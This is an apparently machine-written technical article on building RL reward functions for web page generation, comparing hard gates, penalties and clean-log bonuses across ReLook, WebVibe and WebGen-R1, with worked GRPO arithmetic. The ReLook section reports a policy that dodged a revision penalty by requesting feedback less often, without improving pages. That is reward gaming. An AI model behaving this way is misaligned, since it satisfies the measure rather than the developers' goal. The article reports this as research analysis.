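# Combining runtime error signals with visual judge scores in a single reward for web page generation

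## What runtime errors and screenshots each tell a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by giving each of its outputs a number, called the reward, and adjusting the model to make high-reward outputs more likely. The model being trained is called the policy. In chess or arithmetic, a program can easily compute the reward by checking who won or whether the sum is right. A web page has no single correct answer to check against. Users want it to load, respond to clicks and look decent, and two kinds of evidence help measure this. The runtime error signal consists of the errors recorded when software builds and runs the page. The visual judge score comes from a multimodal model (one that takes images as well as text) that looks at screenshots of the rendered page and rates their quality. Training needs one number per page, so the designer of the reward has to choose how to combine the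 two.

### From generated code to a number

*WebGen-R1* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly typical pipeline. The policy receives a written request for a website and writes the code in React, a common JavaScript library for building interfaces. Without running the code, a program first checks that the required files are there and that the list of packages is valid. It then installs the packages and runs a bundler, which turns the source files into files a browser can load. A local server delivers the result to a headless browser, a browser that runs without a window. The browser opens the site's pages and produces screenshots along with runtime and console logs.

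A few lines of code in Playwright, a library for controlling browsers from a script, can open a page, save a screenshot and attach listeners to the events that the page emits. A page that fails to build never gets this far and has no screenshot to judge, so every reward design needs a rule for such pages.

In *WebCoder* (2026), the visual judge grades a screenshot on several dimensions, which for newly generated pages are design quality, content quality, functionality and render health. Each dimension gets one of five grades, from excellent (1.0) down to broken (0), and a weighted sum of the grades gives a score between 0 and 1. The score is somewhat noisy. When the same judge regraded the same screenshot, its scores had a standard deviation of 0.074, so a page that deserves 0.70 will quite often get 0.63 or 0.77.

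A formula merges this score with the error evidence, and the training algorithm uses the result to update the policy.

### Four classes of error

A build failure means the bundler stops without producing a page. This happens, for example, when the policy writes a shop whose main file imports a shopping-cart component but doesn't write the component itself, so the bundler cannot find the file.

An uncaught exception happens later, in the browser, when the page's JavaScript throws an error that no other code handles. For instance, a script might try to loop over a list of products that does not exist. The browser stops running that piece of code, so whatever it should have drawn or connected is missing. Playwright reports these exceptions through their own event, so a script can count them separately.

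A console error message is any line in the browser's console with the severity "Error". Chrome's developer documentation page *Browser errors were logged to the console* explains that these lines come from either the page's developers or the browser. The messages therefore vary, and some don't reflect a visible problem. React, for example, logs an error during development when list items lack unique keys, but the list usually still displays correctly.

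A failed request occurs when a page requests a file over the network and does not get it, for example because an image address points to a server that no longer exists. Puppeteer, another browser-control library, emits a "requestfailed" event for failed requests, but according to comments in the copy of its source code that Chromium hosts, a response of 404 (not found) or 503 (service unavailable) still counts as a finished request. A measuring script that listens only for "requestfailed" will therefore miss these errors unless it also checks the status codes.

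A simple error count leaves out details that determine how much each error matters. In *Enough with these favicon.ico errors*, Jackson (2017) complained to the developers of WebKit, the engine behind Safari, about console messages reporting that a resource had failed to load with status 404. The resource was favicon.ico, the small icon in a browser tab, which the browser had requested automatically, so the error didn't indicate a fault in the page. If the missing file is instead the script that draws the whole interface, the console shows the same message with a different address, but the user sees a blank screen.

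One remedy is to define runtime errors more narrowly. *EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026) counts a runtime error only when the application raises an uncaught exception, triggers a React error boundary (a component that catches a crash and shows a substitute) or fails to load one of its own code modules. A missing icon does not count under this definition.

### What each kind of evidence misses

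A dead button looks the same as a working one in a screenshot. *WebGen-R1* (Jiang and colleagues) notes that when pages are judged by images alone, a visually perfect interface may conceal broken event handlers, the code that runs when a user clicks. *WebVibe* (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) adds that a page can render and still have dead links or mishandle what the user does. Taking another screenshot after the click may not help, depending on what the judge is asked to rate. The rubric in *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has one of its judges rate only how clear and stable the page looks after the click, and explicitly allows a high score when the action failed.

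The log may miss the dead button too. If the click handler contains a bug, the exception occurs only when somebody clicks, so a script that only loads the page never triggers it. If the policy never attached a handler, no exception occurs at all. Catching these faults requires an interaction probe, a script that operates the page's controls in a real browser and records whether they respond. Probes take time, and *WebGen-R1* rejected the most flexible version, a model that explores the site by itself, as too expensive to use in training.

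An empty page also produces an empty log, because a file with no content runs no scripts and requests no images. A model trained on compiler results alone can therefore end up writing blank pages. The screenshot is better evidence in this case, and the rubric in *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* gives a blank one 0. *CogEvol* (2026) assumes that interactive pages fail in ways that do not overlap, so it uses rules for the deterministic dimensions and a vision-language judge for the subjective ones.

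EvoWeb offers some of the better measurements of how closely errors track quality. In this benchmark, coding agents build 32 web applications through ten successive requests each, or 320 requests per model. An automated browser agent tests the application after every request. The main metric, Grade, runs from 0 to 1. It averages the test scores across all levels of user patience, giving no credit for requests that come after a user would have given up. Nukrai and colleagues tested 14 models and recorded how often the build failed and how often the running application produced an error.

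Runtime errors were associated with low Grades. The Spearman correlation with Grade, which compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1, was −0.72 for runtime errors and −0.52 for build errors. Build errors were rare for most models, but a low build error rate did not guarantee few runtime errors or a high Grade. Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, a fairly small open model from Alibaba, had build errors after 2.5% of requests, but it had runtime errors after 36.6% and the lowest Grade, 0.162.

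These coefficients are correlations across only 14 models (ranking the models in the published results table reproduces both values). They do not show that pages with errors are worse than error-free pages by the same model, or that removing the errors would raise the Grade. A weak model probably produces pages that crash more often and also leave out more of what the user asked for. There are also clear exceptions. GPT 5.6 Terra had runtime errors after only 1.2% of requests, against 3.6% for Kimi K3, yet its Grade was 0.488 and Kimi K3's was 0.684.

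The benchmark's breakdown of failed tests supports the same conclusion. For four of the models, Nukrai and colleagues had another model sort the failures by cause. Runtime and build errors accounted for 2.2% to 17.3% of failures, depending on the model, while missing data or interface elements accounted for 21.3% to 31.2%. Controls that did not react, together with actions that the application accepted without updating its display, made up roughly 15% to 20%. Neither a load-time log nor a single screenshot is likely to reveal these last failures. The exact shares deserve some caution because they rely on a model's judgement, but the sorting would have to be very wrong for crashes to be the main cause.

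### How the number changes the policy

Many web-page trainers use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. Older methods train a second model to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it. For each prompt the policy writes a group of outputs, and each output competes with the rest of its group. The advantage of page i is

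A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

where R_i is the page's reward and the mean and standard deviation run over the group. A positive advantage makes the tokens of that page more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. Two restraints keep the policy from moving too far: the algorithm clips large changes, and a further term (the KL term) penalises drift away from a reference model.

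If a group of four pages has rewards 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8, the mean is 0.35 and the standard deviation is about 0.36, so the advantages are −0.98, −0.98, 0.70 and 1.26. The update pushes the policy towards the last two pages, and more strongly towards the better one. It treats the two pages at zero identically, even if fixing a typo would make one of them the best of the four. Every token in a page also shares the page's advantage, so the update makes the correct parts of a broken page less likely along with the typo.

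Because of the division by the standard deviation, only relative differences between rewards count. If three pages fail and get 0 while the fourth gets any positive reward, the advantages are −0.58 for each failed page and 1.73 for the fourth. An ugly page that renders and scores 0.2 therefore gets the same advantage as a beautiful one that scores 0.9. The division can also magnify noise. Rewards of 0.70, 0.72, 0.74 and 0.76 give advantages from −1.34 to 1.34, although the gaps between them are well within the regrading noise of the judge in *WebCoder*.

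When all four rewards are zero, their mean and standard deviation are also zero, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Standard implementations then set every advantage to 0, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains, and the group contributes no reward-driven gradient, meaning no direction in which to adjust the model. The KL term can still change the policy, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes, but it carries no information about web pages. The same thing happens when all four pages score 0.8, because the reward-driven gradient depends on differences between scores within the group.

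This matters for web pages because total failure is common early in training. *WebGen-R1* (Jiang et al.) notes that even a minor syntax error can drop a page's reward from high to zero. If 30% of pages render and failures are independent, every page will fail in about 24% of groups of four, against 0.3% of groups of sixteen. Real failures are unlikely to be independent, since some prompts are harder than others, so the true rates are probably higher. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) measured the share of problems on which every attempt failed, at successive checkpoints of two GRPO variants, and found a correlation of −0.86 with relative performance, though this doesn't show that the failures caused the lower performance. *DAPO* (2025) deals with the problem by sampling until every group in the batch has both successes and failures, which means generating outputs that training then discards.

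### Four ways to merge the evidence

V(y) is the visual judge's score of a page y. Published rewards combine this score with the error evidence in four main ways, and some systems use more than one.

A hard gate sets the reward to zero, or to some fixed floor, when a check fails, whatever the page looks like:

R(y) = g(y) · V(y), where g(y) is 1 if the page passes the check and 0 if it fails.

A graded penalty depends on the class of failure, so that a failed build can cost more than a stray console message:

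The reward for a page y is R(y) = V(y) − p(c), where V(y) is the visual judge's score, c is the class of failure, and p(c) is the penalty for that class. For a page without errors, p = 0.

Some versions replace the score with a floor for each class of failure instead of subtracting from it. This method is close to a hard gate. The general formula in *WebGen-R1* has one value for pages that fail the static check and another for pages that fail to build, so it could score the two failures differently, but *WebGen-R1* sets both values to 0, which makes the formula a hard gate.

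A third design hands the logs to the judge along with the screenshots and leaves the weighing to the model:

R(y) = J(screenshots of y, logs of y), where J is the judge's score after seeing both.

With fitted weights, the reward is a weighted sum of separate signals, such as the visual score and the number of exceptions:

R(y) = w₁s₁(y) + w₂s₂(y) + … + wₙsₙ(y)

Here the weights come from data on people's preferences. One common method has people choose between two pages, a and b, and models the probability that they choose a as σ(R(a) − R(b)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. The fitted weights are the ones that make the observed choices most probable, so the penalty for an exception depends on how often people rejected pages that had one.

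## Zero reward for pages that fail to render: ReLook and WebVibe

The hard gate is the simplest of the four designs. It multiplies the quality score by 1 if a page passes and by 0 if it fails, so a failed page gets no reward however good it looks. When every page in a group passes, the gate has no effect and GRPO ranks the pages by quality score alone. ReLook and WebVibe both use a hard gate, but they test for quite different things.

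### ReLook: three screenshots and one score

*ReLook* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained two small language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write web pages in rounds. The policy writes a page and can then request feedback. A sandboxed browser renders the page and takes three screenshots, for example after loading and then one and two seconds later. The visual judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, receives all three in a single call, along with the user's request and the page's code. It returns one score for the round and writes comments, which the policy reads before revising the page. The visual score for the whole attempt is the average of its rounds' scores.

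The three timed screenshots capture an animation that runs by itself, but nobody clicks anything between them, so a menu that should open on a click looks the same in all three. The rubric covers interaction, and the judge is given the code that handles the click, but the screenshots don't show what happens when that code runs.

The reward for an output o is

R(o) = V(o) · L(o)

V(o) is the judge's score, between 0 and 1, if every required screenshot is valid, and 0 otherwise. A render failure or a timeout makes a screenshot invalid. The length factor L(o) is 1 below 12,000 tokens and 0 above 14,000. Between those limits it falls linearly, as (14,000 − n)/2,000 for an output of n tokens.

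An output of 13,000 tokens with a visual score of 0.8 therefore gets 0.4. At 14,000 tokens it gets 0, the same as a page that never rendered, so the length factor is effectively a second gate with a sloping edge. Li and colleagues added it to discourage repetition, but it cuts the reward of a long page whether the extra tokens are repetition or content. (A later section takes up whether gates push models toward sparse pages.)

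They also changed how GRPO scales the advantage. They still subtract the group's mean, but they standardise over the training batch instead of within the group. This keeps some information about the size of the scores that the standard formula loses. If only one page in a group of eight renders, a score of 0.9 puts it 0.79 above the group's mean, while a score of 0.2 puts it only 0.18 above, so the page gets a larger advantage for the higher score.

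### What ReLook's zero rule achieved

Li and colleagues expected that giving failed renders zero reward would make rewards sparse early in training, so they told the policy in every prompt to write executable code that a browser can render. The valid render rate, which here appears to mean the share of outputs that yield all the required screenshots, rose from about 40% at the start of training to about 80% at convergence.

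The cause of the rise in render rate is unclear. *ReLook* attributes it to the prompt instruction in the main text, but to the instruction and the zero rule together in the appendix. The appendix's explanation seems more likely, because an instruction that stays the same throughout should have most of its effect at the first step, and the rate climbed during training. But neither version of the paper reports a run without the instruction, or the render rate of a run without the zero rule. At the end of training, one output in five still failed to render.

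Sparse rewards may also have been a smaller problem than Li and colleagues feared, because they sampled eight outputs per prompt. If 40% of outputs render and failures are independent, all eight fail for only 1.7% of prompts. Even if failures clustered on hard prompts, most prompts should still have given the model something to learn from.

Only one experiment tests the zero rule directly. It uses 300 tasks from ArtifactsBench, a benchmark in which a multimodal model scores pages from 0 to 100. Qwen2.5-7B scored 21.59 before training. Training on the visual score alone raised this to 24.89, and adding the zero rule raised it to 25.84. Each figure is an average over three random seeds, but without the spread between seeds it is hard to tell whether the 0.95-point gain from the zero rule is more than noise.

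The gain might not mean better-looking pages either. The evaluator also gives 0 to any page without a valid screenshot, so the score rises when more pages render. If 80% of the test pages rendered, the same share as at the end of training, those pages would average about 32 points, and three more rendered pages in every hundred would account for the whole 0.95 gain. That would still be an improvement, since users want pages that load, but it wouldn't be evidence of better design.

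Changing the judge had about five times the effect of the zero rule. The 2026 conference version of *ReLook* reports that replacing the training judge with the newer Qwen3-VL-32B raised the full system from 27.88 to 32.95 on the same tasks. A model assigned the scores in all these comparisons. In *ArtifactsBench*, Zhang, Li and colleagues found that the benchmark's judge agreed with experts on 90.95% of page pairs in a study of 280 queries. That level of agreement gives more support to large gaps between models than to a gap of one point.

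Most of the remaining gain came from an acceptance rule, which adds a revision to the training example only if it beats the best score so far and gives the policy up to ten tries. The policy often made a page worse after receiving the judge's comments, so Li and colleagues first tried a negative reward for revisions that lowered the score. The policy then requested feedback less often, which avoided the penalty without improving any page, so they replaced the penalty with the acceptance rule. Under the gate, a revision that fails to render scores 0, so it can never replace a working page.

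### WebVibe: the gate in front of functional checks

In *WebVibe*, Jiang and colleagues set a harder task. The policy receives a written description of a site, screenshots of every page and sheets of available images, and must write the whole site as a single React file that needs no external network access. Each training site comes with checks that a program can run in a headless browser. A navigation check clicks a link and verifies that the right page appears and that the Back button returns to the previous page. A widget check might type into a search box and verify that only the matching items remain.

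The reward is

R = g · (0.5F + 0.5V)

F is the share of these checks that the page passes. V is the page's average visual similarity to a set of reference screenshots, as judged by Qwen3.8-27B. Some screenshots show states that appear only after a click, and any state the browser cannot reach scores 0. The gate g is 1 if the code is complete, the interface mounts in React (attaches to the page) without runtime errors, and the page has visible content. Otherwise g is 0.

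A site that passes 12 of 20 checks and has a visual similarity of 0.8 gets a reward of 0.70. If the same site throws an error while mounting, it gets 0. A broken link lowers both scores, because the navigation check fails and the screenshots behind the link become unreachable.

The gate g probably has little effect on the scores of most broken sites. A site that never mounts passes no checks and reaches almost no reference states, so F and V are already close to 0 without the gate. The gate matters for a site that throws an error but still mostly works. The published benchmark figures are consistent with this. Every model's overall score equals the plain average of F and V (72.00 and 82.75 give 77.38 for the best model), so failed pages must already count as zero in both columns, either because they earned zero or because Jiang and colleagues recorded them as zero.

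ReLook's gate has more scoring errors to prevent, because its judge reads the code as well as the screenshots and could give a good score to plausible code that does not run. Li and colleagues give this over-rewarding of malformed code as their reason for the zero rule.

### What WebVibe's training runs show

Jiang and colleagues first fine-tuned the policy to imitate 31,542 verified sites and then trained it with reinforcement learning. The table tracks their 9-billion-parameter model through this training. The gate pass rate is the share of 200 held-out sites for which g = 1, so it is stricter than ReLook's valid render rate. WebVibeBench is their own benchmark, scored with the same formula as the reward. Vision2Web is an outside benchmark of 66 multi-page projects.

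| Stage | Gate pass rate | WebVibeBench score | Vision2Web average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 53.5% | 10.77 | 21.20 |
| After imitation | 94.5% | 69.71 | 27.76 |
| Then GRPO, 100 steps | not reported | 71.57 | 39.77 |
| Or GRPO with self-teacher, 100 steps | not reported | 73.74 | 44.56 |
| GRPO with self-teacher, 200 steps | 97.0% | 77.38 | 48.22 |

Nearly all of the rise in the gate pass rate came from imitation, before the policy had received any reward. Reinforcement learning added 2.5 percentage points. Since failed sites score 0, that increase alone would have raised the overall score by about 1.8 of the 7.7 points gained during reinforcement learning. The rest came from higher scores among the sites that passed, which averaged 73.8 after imitation and 79.8 at the end.

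Reinforcement learning had a larger effect on Vision2Web, where GRPO alone raised the average by 12 points. Jiang and colleagues attribute this gain to fewer truncated files. After imitation, the policy tended to repeat itself on long lists of data until it ran out of tokens, leaving the file unclosed. The gate gives truncated files zero reward, so GRPO trained the policy to loop less.

The explanation is plausible but doesn't show that the gate was necessary. Jiang and colleagues don't report a run without the gate g, and a truncated React file usually doesn't run, so F and V would have been near zero anyway. The delivery rate on Vision2Web, the share of projects that deploy successfully, was 95.5% for both the base model and the final model. For the smaller 4-billion-parameter model, the delivery rate fell from 97.0% to 93.9%, although the average score more than tripled.

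WebVibe compares training with and without strict checks on the imitation data. With 10,000 training sites, dropping the verification step lowered the WebVibeBench score from 54.58 to 47.10 and the gate pass rate from 82.0% to 76.5%. Broken examples evidently make poor training data, but this comparison doesn't test whether a broken attempt should score exactly zero during reinforcement learning.

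### Which errors trip each gate

Only the worst failures trigger both gates. The table shows how each reward treats a given fault, based on the published definitions.

| Fault | ReLook | WebVibe |
|---|---|---|
| Rendering fails or times out | Reward is 0 | Reward is 0 |
| Page loads but is blank | Judge scores the blank picture | Reward is 0 |
| Exception while the page mounts | Judge scores whatever is visible | Reward is 0 |
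| Exception after a click | No direct effect | Lowers F if a check then fails |
| Console error with no other effect | No effect | No effect stated |
| Image fails to load | Sandbox may substitute a local file | May lower V |

ReLook gives render failures and timeouts as examples of an invalid screenshot but doesn't say whether a blank screenshot counts as one. If it doesn't, a page whose script crashed at once would pass the gate and get a low score only if the judge gave it one. WebVibe doesn't define "runtime errors" in detail. An uncaught exception during mounting surely counts. A React warning about missing list keys probably doesn't, since the page still mounts, but an implementation that treated every console line marked "Error" as a runtime error would give such a page zero.

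Errors that occur after the page mounts don't trigger the zero reward in either ReLook or WebVibe. In WebVibe they can still lower the reward through F, because the browser operates the controls and checks the result, but an exception in a control that no check covers has no effect on the reward. ReLook has no such checks, so a click handler that throws an exception lowers the reward only by what the judge deducts after reading the code.

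Failed requests matter little in either system, mainly because of how the browsers are set up. ReLook's sandbox has no network access and replaces external fonts and images with local files, which keeps a slow server from distorting the measurement. The replacement also hides a real fault, because a page can look fine in the screenshot even if the policy made up an image address. WebVibe supplies the images as local files. Its data pipeline checks that these files are intact before a site enters the training set, but the definition of g doesn't mention them.

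ReLook's sandbox would also make console messages a poor signal. Li and colleagues report that it blocks inline scripts, meaning JavaScript written directly into the HTML file. Browsers log a console error for each blocked script, so many ordinary single-file pages would produce errors even if the model's code were correct. Blocking every inline script would also stop most of those pages from working, so the real setup presumably moves the scripts into separate files or makes an exception for them.

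### What a gate gains and what it costs

Giving zero reward to pages that fail to render saves compute, because a page without a valid screenshot does not need judging. *ReLook* used half of its 64 training GPUs to run the judge, and about 60% of outputs at the start of training would have needed no judging. Some systems reject outputs even earlier. *PrismaCoder* (2026), which trains a model to write charts, web pages and vector graphics, gives 0 to any response that contains no valid code of the required type and evaluates it no further. Each early rejection saves two judging calls, one for the code and one for the picture.

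A gate is also more consistent than a judge, which can give the same screenshot different scores. A file that ends in the middle of a function is incomplete every time it is checked. Timeouts are an exception, since a busy machine can cause one. Because a gate gives no credit for broken code, the policy cannot raise its reward with code that only looks convincing.

Giving every failure zero reward doesn't distinguish minor failures from severe ones. In WebVibe, a site with 20 working controls and one exception at start-up gets the same 0 as an empty file, so GRPO pushes the policy away from both equally. WebGen-R1's build gate has the same weakness.

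When failures are rare, giving them zero reward can also shrink the differences in advantage between working pages. Suppose seven pages in a group score 0.60, 0.62 and so on up to 0.72. Under the standard GRPO formula, their advantages range from −1.5 to 1.5. Adding an eighth page that fails the gate and scores zero lowers the mean and increases the standard deviation, so the advantages of the seven working pages now range from 0.10 to 0.64. Even the worst working page is now slightly reinforced, and the gap between best and worst is less than a fifth of what it was. This helps somewhat if the score differences are mostly judge noise, but if they are real, the policy learns about design much more slowly.

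Groups like this are probably common. *WebCoder* also uses the gate as a multiplier:

R = G · (0.6D + 0.4V)

D is the score from deterministic checks, V is the visual judge's score, and the gate G is 1 only if the project builds, has a working entry point and renders in a browser. During the first stage of training, the share of attempts with zero reward rose from 2.6% to 6.3%, while the share scoring at least 0.8 rose from 33.8% to 39.7%. In the second stage, on harder tasks, the zero-reward share fell from 6.5% to 4.9%, so the gate did not steadily reduce failures. At a failure rate of 6.5%, about 42% of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one zero if failures were independent.

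Without changing the reward, Jiang and colleagues use the information that the gate throws away. They pick the lowest-scoring failed attempts in a group and give each one back to the same model with extra evidence in its context. For a site with g = 0, the evidence is the runtime error log. For a site that mounted but failed a check, it is a record of the clicks and, in the full version, a set of before-and-after screenshots. The model with this evidence acts as a teacher. It assigns new probabilities to every token of the failed attempt, and training moves the policy towards them. Training can then correct a wrong import while leaving the rest of the file largely unchanged.

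With text evidence only, this raised the Vision2Web average from 39.77 to 41.45 after the same 100 steps, but left the WebVibeBench score almost unchanged (71.55 against 71.57). Adding the before-and-after screenshots raised the scores to 44.56 and 73.74. Jiang and colleagues didn't test the error log on its own. Since 94.5% of the test sites already passed the gate before reinforcement learning, most of the gain on WebVibeBench probably came from the evidence about clicks.

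## A small bonus for an error-free log: WebGen-R1

Neither ReLook nor WebVibe clearly lowers the reward of a working page for a console error. In *WebGen-R1*, Jiang and colleagues keep a hard gate for sites that don't build and add a small bonus for sites that load without logging any errors. They also tested several bonus sizes, which gives some direct evidence of how much weight an error-free log should get relative to appearance.

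### How the cascade scores a site

The policy starts from a React template with a standard build set-up and a routing skeleton, and fills in the pages, components and styles. The system prompt still requires it to write out the configuration files in full, so the policy can break the build, for example by leaving a package out of package.json.

The static checks come first, and a site that fails any one of them gets 0, even if it would have run. A failed build also gets 0. A site that passes both stages receives the dense reward:

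R = s_vis + 0.1 · s_func + 0.1 · s_cot

Here s_vis is the visual judge's grade for the screenshots, from 0 to 5. The judge is GPT-4o, prompted to grade correct rendering, relevance to the request, layout and modern appearance. s_func is 1 if the runtime and console logs contain no errors, and 0 otherwise. s_cot is 1 if the policy put its planning inside the required tags before writing the code.

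The highest possible reward is 5.2. If the planning tags are there, an attractive site with a grade of 4 gets 4.2 with a clean log and 4.1 without one. The judge's prompt reserves a grade of 0 for pages that are blank, fail to load or don't work at all, so a blank page with an empty log gets 0.2, slightly more than a site that fails to build.

### What a clean log is worth

The bonus for a clean log is 0.1, or 2% of the visual range. A single error removes all of it, so a policy that fixes 49 of 50 errors gains nothing from s_func. In an online shop, a React warning about missing list keys removes the bonus if the console logs it as an error. An exception that stops the product list from loading has the same effect on the bonus, although the judge will probably also give a lower grade because of the empty space.

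The s_func term, which Jiang and colleagues call a "functional integrity score", only measures whether the site loads without errors. A faulty click handler usually doesn't lower it, because the browser never operates the controls.

The bonus is also small compared with the likely noise in the visual grade. In *WebCoder*, the regrading noise would have a standard deviation of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o with a different prompt may be more or less consistent than that judge, but a random change of one grade would be ten times as large as the bonus.

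GRPO can greatly amplify the effect of the bonus when sites in a group get the same visual grade. Such ties are probably common, because the judge's prompt defines only whole-number grades. Suppose all 16 sites in a group get a 4, and half of them have clean logs. The rewards are then 4.2 for the sites with clean logs and 4.1 for the rest. Dividing by the standard deviation turns this gap into advantages of 1 and −1, so the update reinforces sites based on the log alone. If instead half the sites get a 3 and half get a 4, with clean logs equally common in both halves, a clean log raises a site's advantage by only 0.2, while one more point from the judge raises it by about 2.

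So the bonus mostly works as a tie-breaker. That seems sensible for a crude signal, but when the judge gives every page in a group the same score, a harmless warning can determine the ranking of the whole group.

### Training and results

Jiang and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open coding model from Alibaba, on 600 example sites written by GPT-4.1. They then ran 400 steps of GRPO with 16 attempts per prompt and at most 8,192 tokens per attempt. The tasks came from WebGen-Instruct, a set of 6,667 website requests that Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) released with *WebGen-Bench*, the benchmark used for the main evaluation.

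The benchmark has 101 tasks with 647 tests. WebVoyager, a browser agent running on GPT-4o, measures functional success by carrying out the tests, which involve clicking buttons, submitting forms and moving between pages. The valid render rate is the share of sites that render without execution errors. The aesthetic score is GPT-4o's average grade on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Training | Functional success | Aesthetic score | Valid render rate |
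|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 1.59% | 2.73 | 30.56% |
| Imitation of 600 examples | 20.08% | 3.24 | 30.69% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 18.23% | 3.06 | 26.82% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 29.21% | 3.94 | 95.89% |

(The two middle aesthetic scores follow from the published percentage gains.)

After the full training, the model had the highest aesthetic score and valid render rate in the comparison, which included GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its functional success rate was still well below the best result, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 57.72%.

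The increase in sites that render doesn't fully explain the aesthetic gain, because failed sites weren't scored as zero. If they had been, the base model, which renders 30.56% of its sites, could have averaged at most 1.53, but it averaged 2.73. The evidence for better design is therefore stronger than in ReLook, where the evaluator gave failed pages a zero.

The functional gain is harder to interpret, because the reward is computed without clicking anything on the page. Some of the benchmark's tests only check the design, such as whether the background is the requested colour. WebGen-R1 passed 54.92% of these design tests, 30.43% of the tests of displayed data and only 15.90% of the tests of functions. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, had almost the same overall functional success (30.25%) but passed 24.69% of the function tests. WebGen-R1 therefore improved most on the tests that a screenshot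 judge could help with, although the base model had passed none of the function tests.

Reinforcement learning after imitation tripled the valid render rate, from 30.56% to 95.89%, but raised functional success by less than half. If both figures cover the same sites, functional success per rendered site fell from about 65% to 30%. This doesn't show that training made any particular site worse, because the sites that rendered before reinforcement learning may have been easier. The two rates may also cover different sets of sites. Neither render rate corresponds to a whole number of sites out of 101, so Jiang and colleagues probably left some sites out of the render rate or averaged over several runs.

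### Reinforcement learning without the warm-up

Without the imitation stage, reinforcement learning left the valid render rate at 26.82%, slightly below the base model's. The gated reward may have been too sparse, since about 70% of the base model's sites failed.

Sparse rewards alone don't explain the result very well, though. Imitation left the valid render rate almost unchanged, at 30.69%, so both reinforcement learning runs seem to have started with about the same share of failures. Only the run that followed imitation taught the model to avoid them. Groups of 16 sites with none working should also have been rare (about 0.3% of groups if failures are independent).

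An experiment that varied the group size, starting each run from the fine-tuned model, supports the same conclusion. With only two attempts per prompt, about 48% of groups would have had no rendered site at the start, again assuming independence, and so would have provided no signal. The trained model still reached a valid render rate of 90.98%. Increasing the number of attempts to 32 raised that rate to 98.27% and functional success from 22.39% to 34.79%.

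The imitation stage raised functional success from 1.59% to 20.08% without making more sites render, perhaps by showing the model what a complete multi-page project looks like. Reinforcement learning could then strengthen good attempts that the base model almost never produced. If the base model's failures clustered on certain prompts, many groups would contain only zero rewards, so sparse rewards could still be part of the explanation.

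The practical lesson for anyone using a gated reward is to fine-tune a weak model on working examples first. The experiment doesn't show that the gate caused the failure, because Jiang and colleagues didn't report a run that skipped both the gate and the fine-tuning. A softer reward might have failed too.

### What happened with a larger bonus

Jiang and colleagues tested weights of 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 for both the clean-log bonus and the planning bonus, in all 16 combinations. Smaller clean-log weights generally led to higher aesthetic scores and valid render rates, and often to better functional success. Large clean-log weights tended to reduce functional success when the planning weight was small, but it recovered slightly as the planning weight rose. Intermediate planning weights moderately improved aesthetics and rendering. A weight of 0.1 for each bonus gave the best overall results.

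The aesthetic scores are lower because the larger bonus weakens the incentive for ambitious designs that might log an error. At a weight of 1.0, a clean log is worth as much as one point of visual grade, so a plain site with a grade of 3 and no errors ties with a good-looking site that has a grade of 4 and one harmless warning.

More surprisingly, a larger bonus for clean logs went with fewer valid renders. A site that fails to build gets 0 at any weight, so a larger bonus widens the gap in raw reward between a failure and a clean site. GRPO's scaling may explain this result. In a hypothetical group of 16 sites, one fails to build and the other 15 all get a grade of 4, eight with clean logs and seven with an error. The table shows the advantages, assuming that every site earns the 0.1 planning bonus.

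| Site | Advantage with a clean-log weight of 0.1 | Advantage with a clean-log weight of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Renders, clean log | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Renders, at least one error | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| Fails to build | −3.87 | −3.56 |

The larger weight makes the update push the policy away from seven attractive sites that render. If their errors are trivial, much of the code the policy unlearns is good. This could plausibly lower the valid render rate, but no experiment tests this explanation. Some of the trend may also be noise, since a grid of 16 training runs leaves little compute for repeating each setting.

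Measuring functional success requires test cases, which only WebGen-Bench provides, so Jiang and colleagues must have compared the weights on the same 101 tasks they used for the main results. The winning combination may therefore look slightly better than it would on new tasks. The preference for small weights also comes from tests with a signal that treats every error alike. A bonus that ignored harmless warnings might work well with a larger weight.

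### The human check and the shared judge

To check whether the reward matches human opinion, Jiang and colleagues asked three experienced front-end developers to rate 101 generated sites for functionality and visual appeal. They combined the ratings and compared them with the reward model's scores. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, was 0.762, and the Spearman correlation was 0.734.

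This is good agreement for a subjective task. With 101 sites, the 95% confidence interval for the Pearson correlation runs from about 0.67 to 0.83. But if some of the sites were broken, the developers' ratings and the reward scores would both have been low for them, which raises the correlation even if the two differ on which working sites are better. GRPO depends on those finer comparisons because it ranks 16 attempts at the same request.

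The check also provides little evidence about the clean-log bonus, because the visual grade makes up nearly all of the reward and the correlation would hardly change if the bonus were zero. Jiang and colleagues merged the ratings for functionality and appeal, so the result doesn't show whether the reward reflects functionality as well as it reflects appeal.

GPT-4o graded the screenshots during training, assigned the aesthetic scores in the evaluation and drove the browser agent that tested the sites. A policy that learns what GPT-4o rates highly will therefore score well even if people would rate the sites differently. The trained model also had the best aesthetic score on 119 tasks from WebDev Arena, a separate collection of user requests, but GPT-4o was the judge there too. Given this overlap between training and evaluation, WebGen-R1's lead of 0.04 over Claude 3.7 Sonnet in aesthetic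 score is too small to mean much. The rise from 2.73 to 3.94 is more convincing, though a similar rise under a different judge would be stronger evidence.

### AesCoder: execution as one of three scores

In AesCoder, the reward includes a test of the page's controls, which WebGen-R1 lacks. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Aesthetics with Agentic Reward Feedback*, trained two small models to write single-file HTML pages with the reward

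r = 0.1 · r_exec + 0.8 · r_static + 0.1 · r_interact

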